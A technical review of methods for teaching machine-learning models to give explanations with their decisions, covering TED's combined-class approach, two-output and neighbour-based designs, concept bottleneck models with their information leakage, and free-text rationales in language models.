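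Random forest was nearly 100% accurate on the loan data for both labels and explanations, however many explanations there were. Logistic regression was less accurate but stable, and adding explanations improved its label accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points. LightGBM and the support vector machine became erratic when there were many explanations, and average explanation accuracy fell to 50% in some cases. LightGBM's label accuracy was sometimes 40 points lower than when it was trained on labels alone.

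A loss of 40 points would make a system useless for most purposes, and LightGBM is a popular classifier that does well on many other datasets. Better tuning might have prevented the loss. The researchers adjusted only one setting, the minimum number of cases at the end of each branch, and left the others at their defaults. A developer should compare the method with a model trained on labels alone before using it. Random forest's success is also less surprising because the researchers made the explanations from the same kind of threshold tests that its trees use.

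Next, the researchers made the simulated officers less consistent by giving them uncertain limits and having them occasionally misread values. If the chance of misreading is 10%, for example, "medium" becomes "low" 5% of the time and "high" 5% of the time, while "high" becomes "medium" 10% of the time. Because the rules were applied to the altered values, noise could change the decision as well as the explanation.

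No model can predict random errors, so accuracy had to fall. To see how much of the fall was unavoidable, the researchers compared each classifier with an "oracle" that applied the original rules. If noise changes a fifth of the recorded explanations, the oracle scores 80%. Random forest and LightGBM came very close to the oracle at every noise level. LightGBM was stable this time, with only nine explanations to predict. Logistic regression did worse, but its accuracy declined gradually, while the support vector machine's accuracy was still uneven.

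This is good evidence that occasional random mistakes do not stop a classifier from learning the underlying rules. Such mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but differences between real officers may not. Suppose one officer handles every application from one town and prefers to cite "short credit history" when high debt would also justify the refusal. The model could learn to give that reason to applicants from that town. It would score well on explanation accuracy, but its explanations would partly reflect which officer handled the application.

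### Filling in missing explanations

Hind and colleagues also tested a way to use recorded decisions that have no explanations:

1. Take the cases that have explanations and train a model to predict the explanation from the features and the recorded decision.
2. Use this model to fill in the missing explanations.
3. Train the combined-class model on the full dataset, with both original and filled-in explanations.

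The experiments used a separately trained model for each decision in the first step, such as one for approvals and one for refusals, so a refused application could only receive a reason that officers had used for refusals. This is easier than explaining a new case, because the decision is already known and rules out many reasons.

The researchers deleted explanations at random from the training data. Accuracy fell only slightly when 10% of the explanations remained, and moderately when 1% remained, except with the unstable support vector machine. Adding noise to the limits did not greatly reduce performance either. After cleaning, the loan data had 9,871 records, about 7,900 of which were available for training in each run. The 10% condition therefore used about 790 explanations, and the 1% condition about 79, or on average fewer than nine examples of each possible explanation.

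If this held for real experts, the method would require much less work from them. A bank could ask its officers to explain 800 applications instead of 8,000. But Hind and colleagues suggested that so few examples were enough because the concepts in these datasets are logical. Less clear-cut judgements might take many more examples to learn.

Explanations deleted at random are also probably easier to fill in than those missing from real records. A bank might have explanations only for recent decisions or for refusals that applicants had challenged. If its lending policy changed in 2022, a model trained on recent explanations would attach the new policy's reasons to decisions officers made under the old one. Those reasons might fit the features and the decisions, but they would be guesses about what the officers might have said. A final model trained on thousands of such guesses could look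 more consistent than the officers were.

If the person who explains an old decision disagrees with it, the combined-class method will learn the mismatched label and explanation like any other pair. Hind and colleagues did not settle what a system should do when its predicted label and explanation contradict each other, though they suggested that filling in explanations from the recorded labels might help.

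### Use since 2020

The 2020 paper listed explanations written by people as future work. Besides asking experts directly, Hind and colleagues proposed having people apply an expert's written rules and use their own judgement where a rule was unclear. Such a test would show how the method handles human mistakes and ambiguity, but not whether it can learn an expert's unwritten knowledge.

Published uses of the combined-class method since then seem to be few and close to IBM's own examples. Arya and colleagues' 2021 review describes work with a bank's data scientists, a chip manufacturer, a corporate IT division and a financial regulator, as well as the FICO competition. None of these accounts describes a use of TED. The bank's data scientists wanted to know which features mattered most to a model, which ones drove a particular decision, what small change would alter it, and whether similar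 cases got the same decision. The toolkit's other methods addressed all four questions, which TED could not have done because it does not examine the model.

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) applied IBM's TED software to synthetic data from the toolkit's own employee-retention tutorial. This was done to show that a formal catalogue of explanation types could classify TED's output correctly, so the work adds no evidence about real experts.

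TED is still available in version 0.3.0 of AI Explainability 360, which lists it under "local direct explanations", meaning explanations of single cases that come from the model itself. The documentation groups it with "directly interpretable" methods such as short rule sets. This label could mislead a developer, because the classifier inside TED may be a forest of 100 trees or a neural network.

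Researchers soon tried other designs. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), by members of the same IBM group, calls the combined-class method a "simple instantiation" of TED and explores more sophisticated ones. *CLSGen* (2026) trained a language model with separate outputs for the label and a written explanation, using explanations that a language model had generated. A model with separate outputs does not need a class for every pair, so it can handle explanations even when no two are worded the same.

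## Separate outputs and explanations borrowed from similar cases

The combined-class method needs enough training examples of every pair of label and explanation. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* covers two designs that avoid this requirement. One is a neural network with separate outputs for the label and the explanation. The other finds past cases that resemble the new one and reuses their labels and explanations.

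### One network with two outputs

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. In a two-output model, the early layers are shared, and the network then splits into two branches, one producing the label and the other the explanation. In a loan model, the shared layers might compute something like the applicant's overall debt burden. One branch would use it to approve or refuse the loan, and the other to choose a reason.

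Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much explanation errors count relative to label errors. Suppose a change to the shared layers would lower the label loss by 0.03 but raise the explanation loss by 0.02. With λ = 1, the total loss falls by 0.01, so training pushes towards the change. With λ = 5, the total rises by 0.07, so training pushes against it. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier with an untrained explanation branch. This trade-off arises only in the shared layers, because each branch affects only its own loss.

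In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) tried a range of weights for the explanation loss on ten image datasets. Their explanations were software-computed scores for how much each patch of an image mattered, not experts' reasons. Average label accuracy was 91.0% without explanation training, 90.2% when the explanation loss had a ninth of the label loss's weight, and 88.6% when it had nine times the weight. The explanations were about equally good at both weights.

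### Finding similar cases

The other design turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. For a new case, software finds the k training cases with the closest embeddings and averages their labels and explanations, giving closer cases more weight:

ŷ = Σ vᵢyᵢ / Σ vᵢ

ê = Σ vᵢeᵢ / Σ vᵢ

vᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose two neighbours have 75% and 25% of the weight. If people rated their smells 60 and 40 for pleasantness, the predicted pleasantness is 55. If the "musky" ratings were 8 and 4, the predicted explanation includes a "musky" rating of 7. When labels or explanations are categories, the method in effect takes a vote among the neighbours.

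Any neural classifier already produces an embedding, in the last layer before its output. But that embedding tends to group cases by label, not by reason. A low earner and a heavy borrower might sit side by side because the bank refused both. Codella and colleagues therefore trained embeddings on pairs of cases, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

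cos(f_a, f_b) = (f_a · f_b) / (‖f_a‖ ‖f_b‖)

For cases a and b with embeddings f_a and f_b, the label loss is

L_y(a, b) = 1 − cos(f_a, f_b), if the labels are similar

L_y(a, b) = max(cos(f_a, f_b) − m, 0), if the labels are different

The first line pulls cases with similar labels together. The second pushes cases with different labels apart until their cosine similarity falls to the margin m. With m = 0.25, a pair with a cosine of 0.6 has a loss of 0.40 if the labels are similar and 0.35 if they are different. A pair with different labels and a cosine of 0.1 has no loss because its cosine is already below the margin.

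The explanation loss L_e has the same form, with explanations in place of labels. A developer can combine the two as L_y + w × L_e, where w plays the role of λ. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar. For pleasantness, rated from 0 to 100, the researchers treated ratings within 10 points as similar and ratings more than 20 points apart as different. Pairs in between did not affect the label loss.

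This design needs only a way to judge whether two explanations are alike, so the groups of explanations it uses don't need names. It can also show the reader the similar cases. Averaging suits explanations given as ratings or categories, but there is no obvious way to average written sentences.

### The skin-lesion test

The skin-lesion test used 600 images and three diagnoses: melanoma, seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and benign mole. The explanations were groups of similar-looking images that Codella, Lin and colleagues had collected for an earlier system, described in *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)* (2018). A non-expert who knew the diagnoses formed 20 groups of melanomas, 12 of keratoses and 15 of moles. An explanation is therefore a comparison, such as "this looks like these other melanomas", with no medical reason.

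| Method | Label accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on diagnoses | 70.45% | none |
| Ordinary network, trained on groups | 66.28% | 41.07% |
| Two outputs, λ = 1 | 65.44% | 44.74% |
| Two outputs, λ = 25 | 71.45% | 43.24% |
| Neighbours, embedding trained on pairs by diagnosis | 71.79% | 16.19% |
| Neighbours, embedding trained on pairs by group | 73.29% | 33.72% |

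Each group belongs to one diagnosis, so training the network on groups is in effect the combined-class method. This network got 25 fewer diagnoses right than the network trained on diagnoses alone. There was no such drop in accuracy in the first tests on tic-tac-toe and loans.

With λ = 25, the two-output model got about six more diagnoses and 13 more groups right than the ordinary networks. Six is too few to show an improvement, because with 600 test images and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone typically changes the number of correct diagnoses by about 11. The researchers tried nine values of λ, and 25 was the only one that beat the ordinary network on diagnoses. With the other eight, including the neighboring values of 10 and 50, the model got between 16 and 43 fewer right, so the gain at 25 may well be luck.

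The best neighbour method got 17 more diagnoses right than the ordinary network, and it did better at all six values of k tested. But it also gained eight of those 17 when the embedding learned from diagnoses alone, so only about nine came from the visual groups.

The same method got 44 fewer groups right than the network trained on groups, probably because of how the researchers chose pairs. They pulled images from the same group together and pushed images with different diagnoses apart, but ignored pairs with the same diagnosis and different groups, so nothing in the training separated one kind of melanoma from another. The earlier CHAI system offers some support for this explanation. When its training also pushed such pairs apart, the number of images from the right group among the 40 nearest rose from 13.3 to 14.0. Melanoma detection fell slightly, from 0.786 to 0.776 on a scale where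 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of these models was a strong diagnostic system. About 67% of the images in the dataset are benign moles, so a program that always answered "benign mole" would be about 67% accurate. Label accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight, although clinics don't consider them equally bad.

### Odours and photographs

The odour test was much smaller. Models learned from 338 molecules and predicted how pleasant another 69 smell. The explanations were 19 other ratings of each smell, averaged over 49 people. The researchers scored pleasantness both on its original scale and as low, medium or high.

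A random forest trained on pleasantness alone put 36 of the 69 molecules in the right band (52%). The best neighbour method used an embedding trained on pleasantness and the other ratings together. It got 45 right (65%) by copying the single nearest molecule, but only 37 with two neighbours and 31 with 20. Neighbours from a network trained only on pleasantness got up to 42 right, so the other ratings account for three of the nine additional correct molecules.

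The neighbour method that did best on bands had an average error of 10.5 points on the original scale, while a simple linear model trained without explanations had the lowest error, 8.6 points. The two measures can disagree because scoring by band doesn't account for the size of an error. The high band starts at about 50, so if a molecule's true rating is 52, a prediction of 48 is four points out but in the wrong band, while a prediction of 75 is 23 points out but in the right one.

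Training on the explanations did not improve the predicted explanations either. The most accurate predictions came from averaging the ratings of five neighbours in the embedding trained only on pleasantness.

Codella and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 1,000 photographs that people had rated for beauty. The explanations were ratings of 11 attributes related to how professional photographers judge images. An ordinary network sorted 414 photographs correctly into three quality bands. A two-output model with λ = 1,000 got 473 right, a gain too large to be explained by the choice of test photographs alone. With λ = 2,500, it got only 319 right. The best λ was 25 for skin lesions and 1,000 for photographs, so a developer has to search for it again on each dataset, using data kept separate from the final test.

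The neighbour method did better still on the photographs, getting 511 right when its embedding learned from quality alone and 526 when it also learned from the attributes. Most of this gain came from the neighbour method and a small part from the explanations, whereas on the skin lesions the two had contributed about equally. The two-output models predicted the explanations more accurately in both image tests, so the better design depends on whether labels or explanations matter more.

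### Outputs that can contradict each other

The combined-class method can only output pairs of decisions and reasons that appear in its training data. A two-output model has no such limit, and could approve a loan while giving "too much existing debt" as the reason. Software can block this by allowing only reasons that experts have used for the chosen decision. This makes the outputs consistent without making the decision depend on the reason.

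Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the structure as c ← x → y, where x is the input, c the explanation (concepts such as "bone spur") and y the label. No arrow runs from c to y, so if a radiologist corrects the model's prediction about a bone spur, the model's arthritis grade stays the same. Training the model to predict concepts as well can still improve its labels. On a task with 200 bird species, it reduced label errors from 17.5% to 16.2%, presumably because learning about wings and beaks improved the layers that both outputs share.

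Sharing layers also does not guarantee that the label and the explanation depend on the same parts of a model. Yoshikawa and colleagues measured which parts of their image models mattered for each. In the smaller of two models, the overlap was nearly complete in the first six of 12 layers, with correlations of 0.90 or more, but the correlation fell to 0.43 in the last layer. Overall, training on explanations did not detectably increase the overlap compared with models trained only to classify.

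The same structure appears in language models. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small models to produce both labels and written rationales, using the same loss with λ. One input prefix calls for the label and another for the rationale, so the model can give a label without writing a rationale. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also means that the rationale plays no part in producing the label.

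*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of contradictory outputs from a model trained this way on notes from a Canadian telephone health line. A baby had repeatedly gasped for air. The model's rationale was that the episodes "require immediate evaluation", but its decision was to see a doctor within 24 hours. The correct decision was to go to the emergency department at once.

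Their solution is to predict the decision first and then give it to the model as input for the rationale. During training, the model at first sees the correct decision and later mostly its own prediction, so that it practises explaining the decisions it will make. Another language model scored how well the rationales fitted the decisions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the medium-sized model's average rose from about 4.1 to 4.4. Some of the gain may come from an extra stage of training on rationales. The method also matches the two factors in TED's equation, because the rationale now depends on the decision, which the model still predicts without using the rationale.

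*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2024) adds a third term to the loss, which penalises differences between a summary of the words the model predicts for its label and a summary of those it predicts for its rationale. This encourages the label and rationale to agree, but they can agree without either one affecting the other.

Neighbour methods link decisions to evidence more closely. If a model computes its label by averaging five past cases, those cases determined the label, and showing them is faithful in that respect. This holds only if the cases are retrieved with the same embedding that produces the decision. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn that finding look-alikes with a separate model would be "persuasion rather than justification" in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*.

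Liu and colleagues trained a single embedding on both labels and people's judgements of which images look alike. Crowd workers without medical training then diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they saw the most similar healthy and diseased examples but not the model's prediction. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% when the examples came from an embedding trained only on labels and 66% when the examples were random. Accuracy rose to 90% when the workers saw the most similar example from the class the model had predicted and the least similar one from the other class. The researchers advise against this because it steers people towards the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

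Even when a model's decision really does come from the neighbours it retrieves, they do not show why the model placed them close to the new case. A bank's model might match a new applicant with five people from the same district whom officers had refused for "insufficient salary". The refusal would come from those five cases, but the borrowed reason would hide that the model had matched them by address.

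## Computing the decision from the explanation

A developer can tie a model's decision to its reason by having the model predict the explanation first, then compute the decision from the explanation alone. Koh and colleagues call this design a concept bottleneck model and trace it to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals. A later melanoma system also diagnoses from the skin features it detects. A language model that writes its reasoning before its answer follows a looser version of the same order.

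### From input to concepts to label

The training data have the same three parts as TED's, but each explanation is a list of concepts with a value for each. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity of arthritis. The model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns the x-ray x into predicted concepts ĉ. The second stage, f, turns those concepts into a predicted label ŷ and never receives the x-ray. Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

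- Independent training fits g to the experts' concept values, and separately fits f to predict labels from those same expert values. The second stage meets g's predictions, mistakes included, only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual errors.
- Joint training fits both at once, using the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. This allows g to adjust its concept predictions in ways that improve the label.

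The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.44 for independent training, 0.42 for the other two methods and 0.44 for an ordinary network. Accuracy did fall on the bird-species task, which used 112 concepts such as wing colour. The joint model misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs and the other two in about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

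A user can also correct a concept and see how the label changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can set its value to "none", and f recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by using software to replace predicted concept values with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model benefited most when all ten were corrected, because its second stage had learned from correct values.

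This design seems to guarantee faithfulness. The second stage receives only the concept values, so two x-rays with identical values must get the same grade, and the list of values contains everything that f used. If f is a weighted sum, anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed.

The guarantee is useful only if the concepts describe the case and don't just repeat the decision. Suppose loan officers record "insufficient salary" only when they refuse someone. If a model computes "refuse" from that reason, its reason will always match its decision, but it may have predicted the reason from the applicant's district. The guarantee also assumes that the numbers passed between the stages represent the concepts they are named after, which is often false.

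### JOEL and the fraud analysts

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to online payments. Its system, JOEL, is for fraud analysts at the company Feedzai, who decide whether to accept or reject doubtful transactions. A transaction's data pass through five hidden layers to a "semantic" layer, which scores concepts such as "suspicious email" and "high speed ordering". A decision layer then computes the fraud prediction from those scores. All the layers are trained together to minimize the sum of the decision loss and the concept loss.

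The researchers had 9.3 million transactions from an online retailer, about 2% of them fraudulent, but no concept labels. They had an older system of fraud rules, and specialists supervised about 300 links between those rules and the concepts. For example, a rule that detects a customer who has tried several cards in the past week is linked to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Software used these links to label the transactions.

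Three analysts then labelled 1,561 transactions by hand, choosing a decision and the concepts behind it for each one. The researchers used 1,000 of these for further training, which they call human teaching, and kept the other 561 for testing.

They scored each concept by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen transaction that has the concept than to one that doesn't. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

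| Concept | Rule-made labels | Analysts' labels, before teaching | Analysts' labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing or shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
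| High speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The model had learned the rules' version of the concepts, which differed from the analysts'. Teaching helped with most of the warning signs, especially "suspicious items", but four of the twelve concepts still scored below 0.5, including all three that count in a customer's favour. Few of the old rules covered legitimate behaviour, and Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may also have disagreed about what some concepts meant. In a small check, the analysts themselves were only 60% to 64% accurate.

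Computing the decision from the concepts did not make JOEL worse at detecting fraud. The best version caught 22.8% of fraud while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate payments. The researchers also trained 71 networks that output concepts and decisions in parallel. Only one of these ranked among the 15 best at detecting fraud, although some predicted the concepts better.

An AUC of 0.33 for "good customer history" means that, given one transaction with a good customer history and one without, the model ranks them the wrong way round about two times in three. The score would mislead an analyst, but the decision layer can still use it by giving it a negative weight. Any score that helps separate fraud from honest payments is useful to that layer, whatever the score is called. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that a network whose decisions come with concepts does not necessarily use the concepts'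 meaning.

### How a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when a concept carries information about the label that isn't part of the concept's stated meaning. It can occur even when every concept prediction is correct.

Suppose 100 loan applicants all have high debt, and officers refused the 50 who live in one district and approved the other 50. A model given only the fact that the debt was high would get half of these decisions right. But suppose g gives "high debt" a probability of 0.99 for applicants from the first district and 0.51 for the rest. Both values count as "present", so the concept is correct for all 100 applicants. The second stage can then get all 100 decisions right by refusing everyone above 0.75 and approving everyone below it. Every refused applicant would see "high debt" as the reason, although only the district separates them from those who got a loan.

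Correcting concepts by hand then causes errors. If a loan officer confirms that an approved applicant has high debt and changes the model's score for that concept from 0.51 to 1, the model refuses the loan.

Joint training rewards this kind of code. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If g outputs 0.99 for everyone, the average concept loss is 0.01 and the label loss is 0.69, because f can only guess. If g instead outputs 0.51 or 0.99 to encode the label, the concept loss rises to 0.34, but the label loss can fall close to zero. With λ = 1, the total falls from 0.70 to 0.34. With λ = 5, the total would rise from 0.74 to 1.71, so training would discourage this code, but a subtler code of 0.90 and 0.99 would still lower the total to 0.29.

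Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in the knee x-ray models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck and compared each with an "oracle" that predicted severity from that concept's recorded value. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. The number labelled "bone spur", for example, evidently also encoded a lot of other information about severity.

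Independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. But even with independent training, when they mapped which pixels in the bird photographs affected the "wing pattern" concept, the maps covered the whole bird, not just the wing. They caution that such maps may not suit these models.

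*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed with handwritten digits that sequential training can leak too. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the label was whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always absent, and a model using their true values could reach at most 50% accuracy. The model reached 69%. The predicted probability of "is a four" also measures how much a digit looks like a four, and this helped the model tell odd digits from even ones, even though the first stage had not been trained to help with that task.

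They also tested what happens when a concept is missing. The label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. A model trained jointly with only two of the facts reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given those two facts' true values reached 0.875. Adding an unlabelled unit for the third fact did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that fact and sometimes picked up information about the other two. Training concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

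The most obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before f receives it, which removes the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information, because f can learn from their combinations. Rounding therefore works best with independent training, where f learns only from the experts' values and so cannot learn a code hidden in g's predictions.

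### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on artificial images of coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, one model performed as well as the true concepts allowed, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The models were trained identically except that the second had a tenth of the weight on its concept loss.

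Their leakage score for a concept compares what its prediction and its true value each reveal about the label:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the 100 loan applicants, the true value of "high debt" gives no information about the decision because it is the same for everyone. Its predicted probability completely determines the decision, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much information the predicted concepts give about each other beyond what their true values give.

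Across eight datasets, the first score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy models lost when all their concepts were corrected. The score was near zero for independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts. As the loan example would suggest, raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Very high values of λ made the label hard to learn.

However, a low score does not prove faithfulness. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one type of concept model because that model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing leaks through them.

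*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer match the images, and retrain the model. If its decisions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, or 10% for ten classes. The paper's model passed, but an established alternative whose second stage takes continuous concept scores as input leaked strongly.

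### The price of a strict bottleneck

Experts rarely list every concept that matters. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the image contains clues about spread, the model may learn to encode them in its "tumour grade" value. Removing this leaked information would make the explanation more faithful but the recommendation worse.

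The loss in accuracy can be large. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) penalized any information in a concept's internal value that its true value cannot explain. On a dataset where the concepts carried little information about the label, the strictest version of the penalty cut label accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. On a bird dataset with an incomplete list of concepts, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. They argue that this loss is acceptable because the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but few hospitals would accept a model with 25% accuracy.

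Many developers instead add a side path, a set of unlabelled units that carry information from the input to the label without passing through the concepts. This restores accuracy but removes the guarantee, since the side path could carry an applicant's district. It also makes corrections less reliable. As Koh and colleagues pointed out, changing the "bone spur" concept by hand does not change any information about bone spurs that the side path carries.

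Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often a prediction stays the same when the side path is switched off. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side path, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. In a model that predicted whether people in photographs were young, a penalty for this reliance shifted much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a side path by training the second stage on an opaque model's predictions as well as the labels.

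*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with a side path of 500 units identified 73.3%. To keep corrections useful, the second model's training also penalized its errors when every concept had its true value. The two models relied on much the same concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

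This is good evidence that the concepts still mattered. But the gain of almost 26 points means that at least a quarter of the birds got a correct label that the strict model missed, and the listed concepts may not explain those labels. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list. A strict model can if nothing leaks, because its concepts then account for every prediction, including its additional mistakes.

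Corrections can also make predictions worse when a user makes only a few, as users normally would. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, 91.2% of these sequences at some point made predictions worse on average than with no corrections. Penalising this during training reduced the figure to 51.4% and barely affected accuracy. The harm was usually slight, but a user still could not assume that each correction would help.

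Leakage can help developers find gaps in a list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well the label can be predicted from concept probabilities and from yes-or-no values. If "high debt" predicts refusals much better as a probability, experts can look for what the list is missing. They might find a legitimate reason, such as a short credit history, and add it. If they instead find the applicant's district, which is not a legitimate reason, adding concepts will not fix the bank's problem.

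## Explanations written as free text

A language model can learn to write its explanations as ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of reasons or concepts. This lets it explain more kinds of decisions, but the explanations are harder to check.

### Training on sentences

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To teach it explanations, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and trains it further on labelled cases, a step known as fine-tuning. Each case has a target text containing both the label and the explanation, such as "Reject. Debt repayments already take up most of the applicant's salary." The loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of the target:

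loss = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here x is the input and tₖ is the target's kth token. The label may be a single token and the explanation 20, so the explanation usually contributes most of the loss. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, corrected for this by weighting the two parts of the loss, as in a two-output model. Of the nine weightings they tried, giving the label 60% of the weight produced the best label accuracy on validation data.

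### Where the explanation goes

Developers can arrange the label y and the explanation e in three ways:

- **Answer then explanation:** p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | x, y). The model writes the label first, so the explanation cannot influence it. Training on explanations can still change the model's labels, as it can in a two-output model.
- **Explanation then answer:** p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) p(y | x, e). The explanation can influence the label, but the input is still available, so the model may ignore what it has just written.
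- **Pipeline:** p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) p(y | e). One model writes the explanation, and a second model computes the label from that text alone. The input can affect the label only through the explanation.

The first equation comes from TED, and the second is equally general. The pipeline's equation holds only if the explanation contains everything in the input that matters for the label. Suppose the first model writes "The applicant owes £20,000." This could be a good reason to refuse someone on a low salary, but the second model never receives the salary.

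An explanation written before the answer can also do harm, because its mistakes can carry over into the answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of fine-tuning on written reasoning, notes that putting the reasoning after the answer limits the build-up of errors.

### Explanations from crowd workers

The early experiments used explanations from crowd workers. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The 6,325 workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that supported it and then explained it in writing. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each test pair. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of about 10% overall and 20% where one sentence followed from the other. In those cases, workers often gave only part of the reason.

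The researchers then trained models in two of the arrangements and graded about 100 explanations from each:

| Arrangement | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | none |
| Answer then explanation | 84.0% | 35% |
| Pipeline | 81.6% | 50% |
| Pipeline with attention | 81.7% | 64% |

The pipelines were about two points less accurate on labels than the answer-first model, but wrote much better explanations. The models differed in more than the order of answer and explanation. About half of the improvement in explanations came from attention, which lets a model look back at individual input words as it writes. The researchers also chose the answer-first model for its label accuracy and the pipelines for how well they predicted the words of the explanations.

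A separate classifier recovered the correct label from the workers' explanations alone 96.8% of the time, probably in part because of their phrasing. "A woman is a person" could support either "follows" or "contradicts", depending on the sentences being compared, but people tend to word the two cases differently. The first model in a pipeline may therefore determine the label when it generates a sentence pattern, and the wording may then reveal that label to the next model. This would be a form of leakage, like the hidden codes in concept bottlenecks.

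Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether generating an explanation before choosing an answer improves accuracy. Crowd workers explained the answers to multiple-choice questions. The resulting dataset, CoS-E, has 7,610 explanations for training and 950 for validation. One language model was trained to write similar explanations, and a second model chose an answer given the question, the choices and the generated explanation. Validation accuracy rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6% with them.

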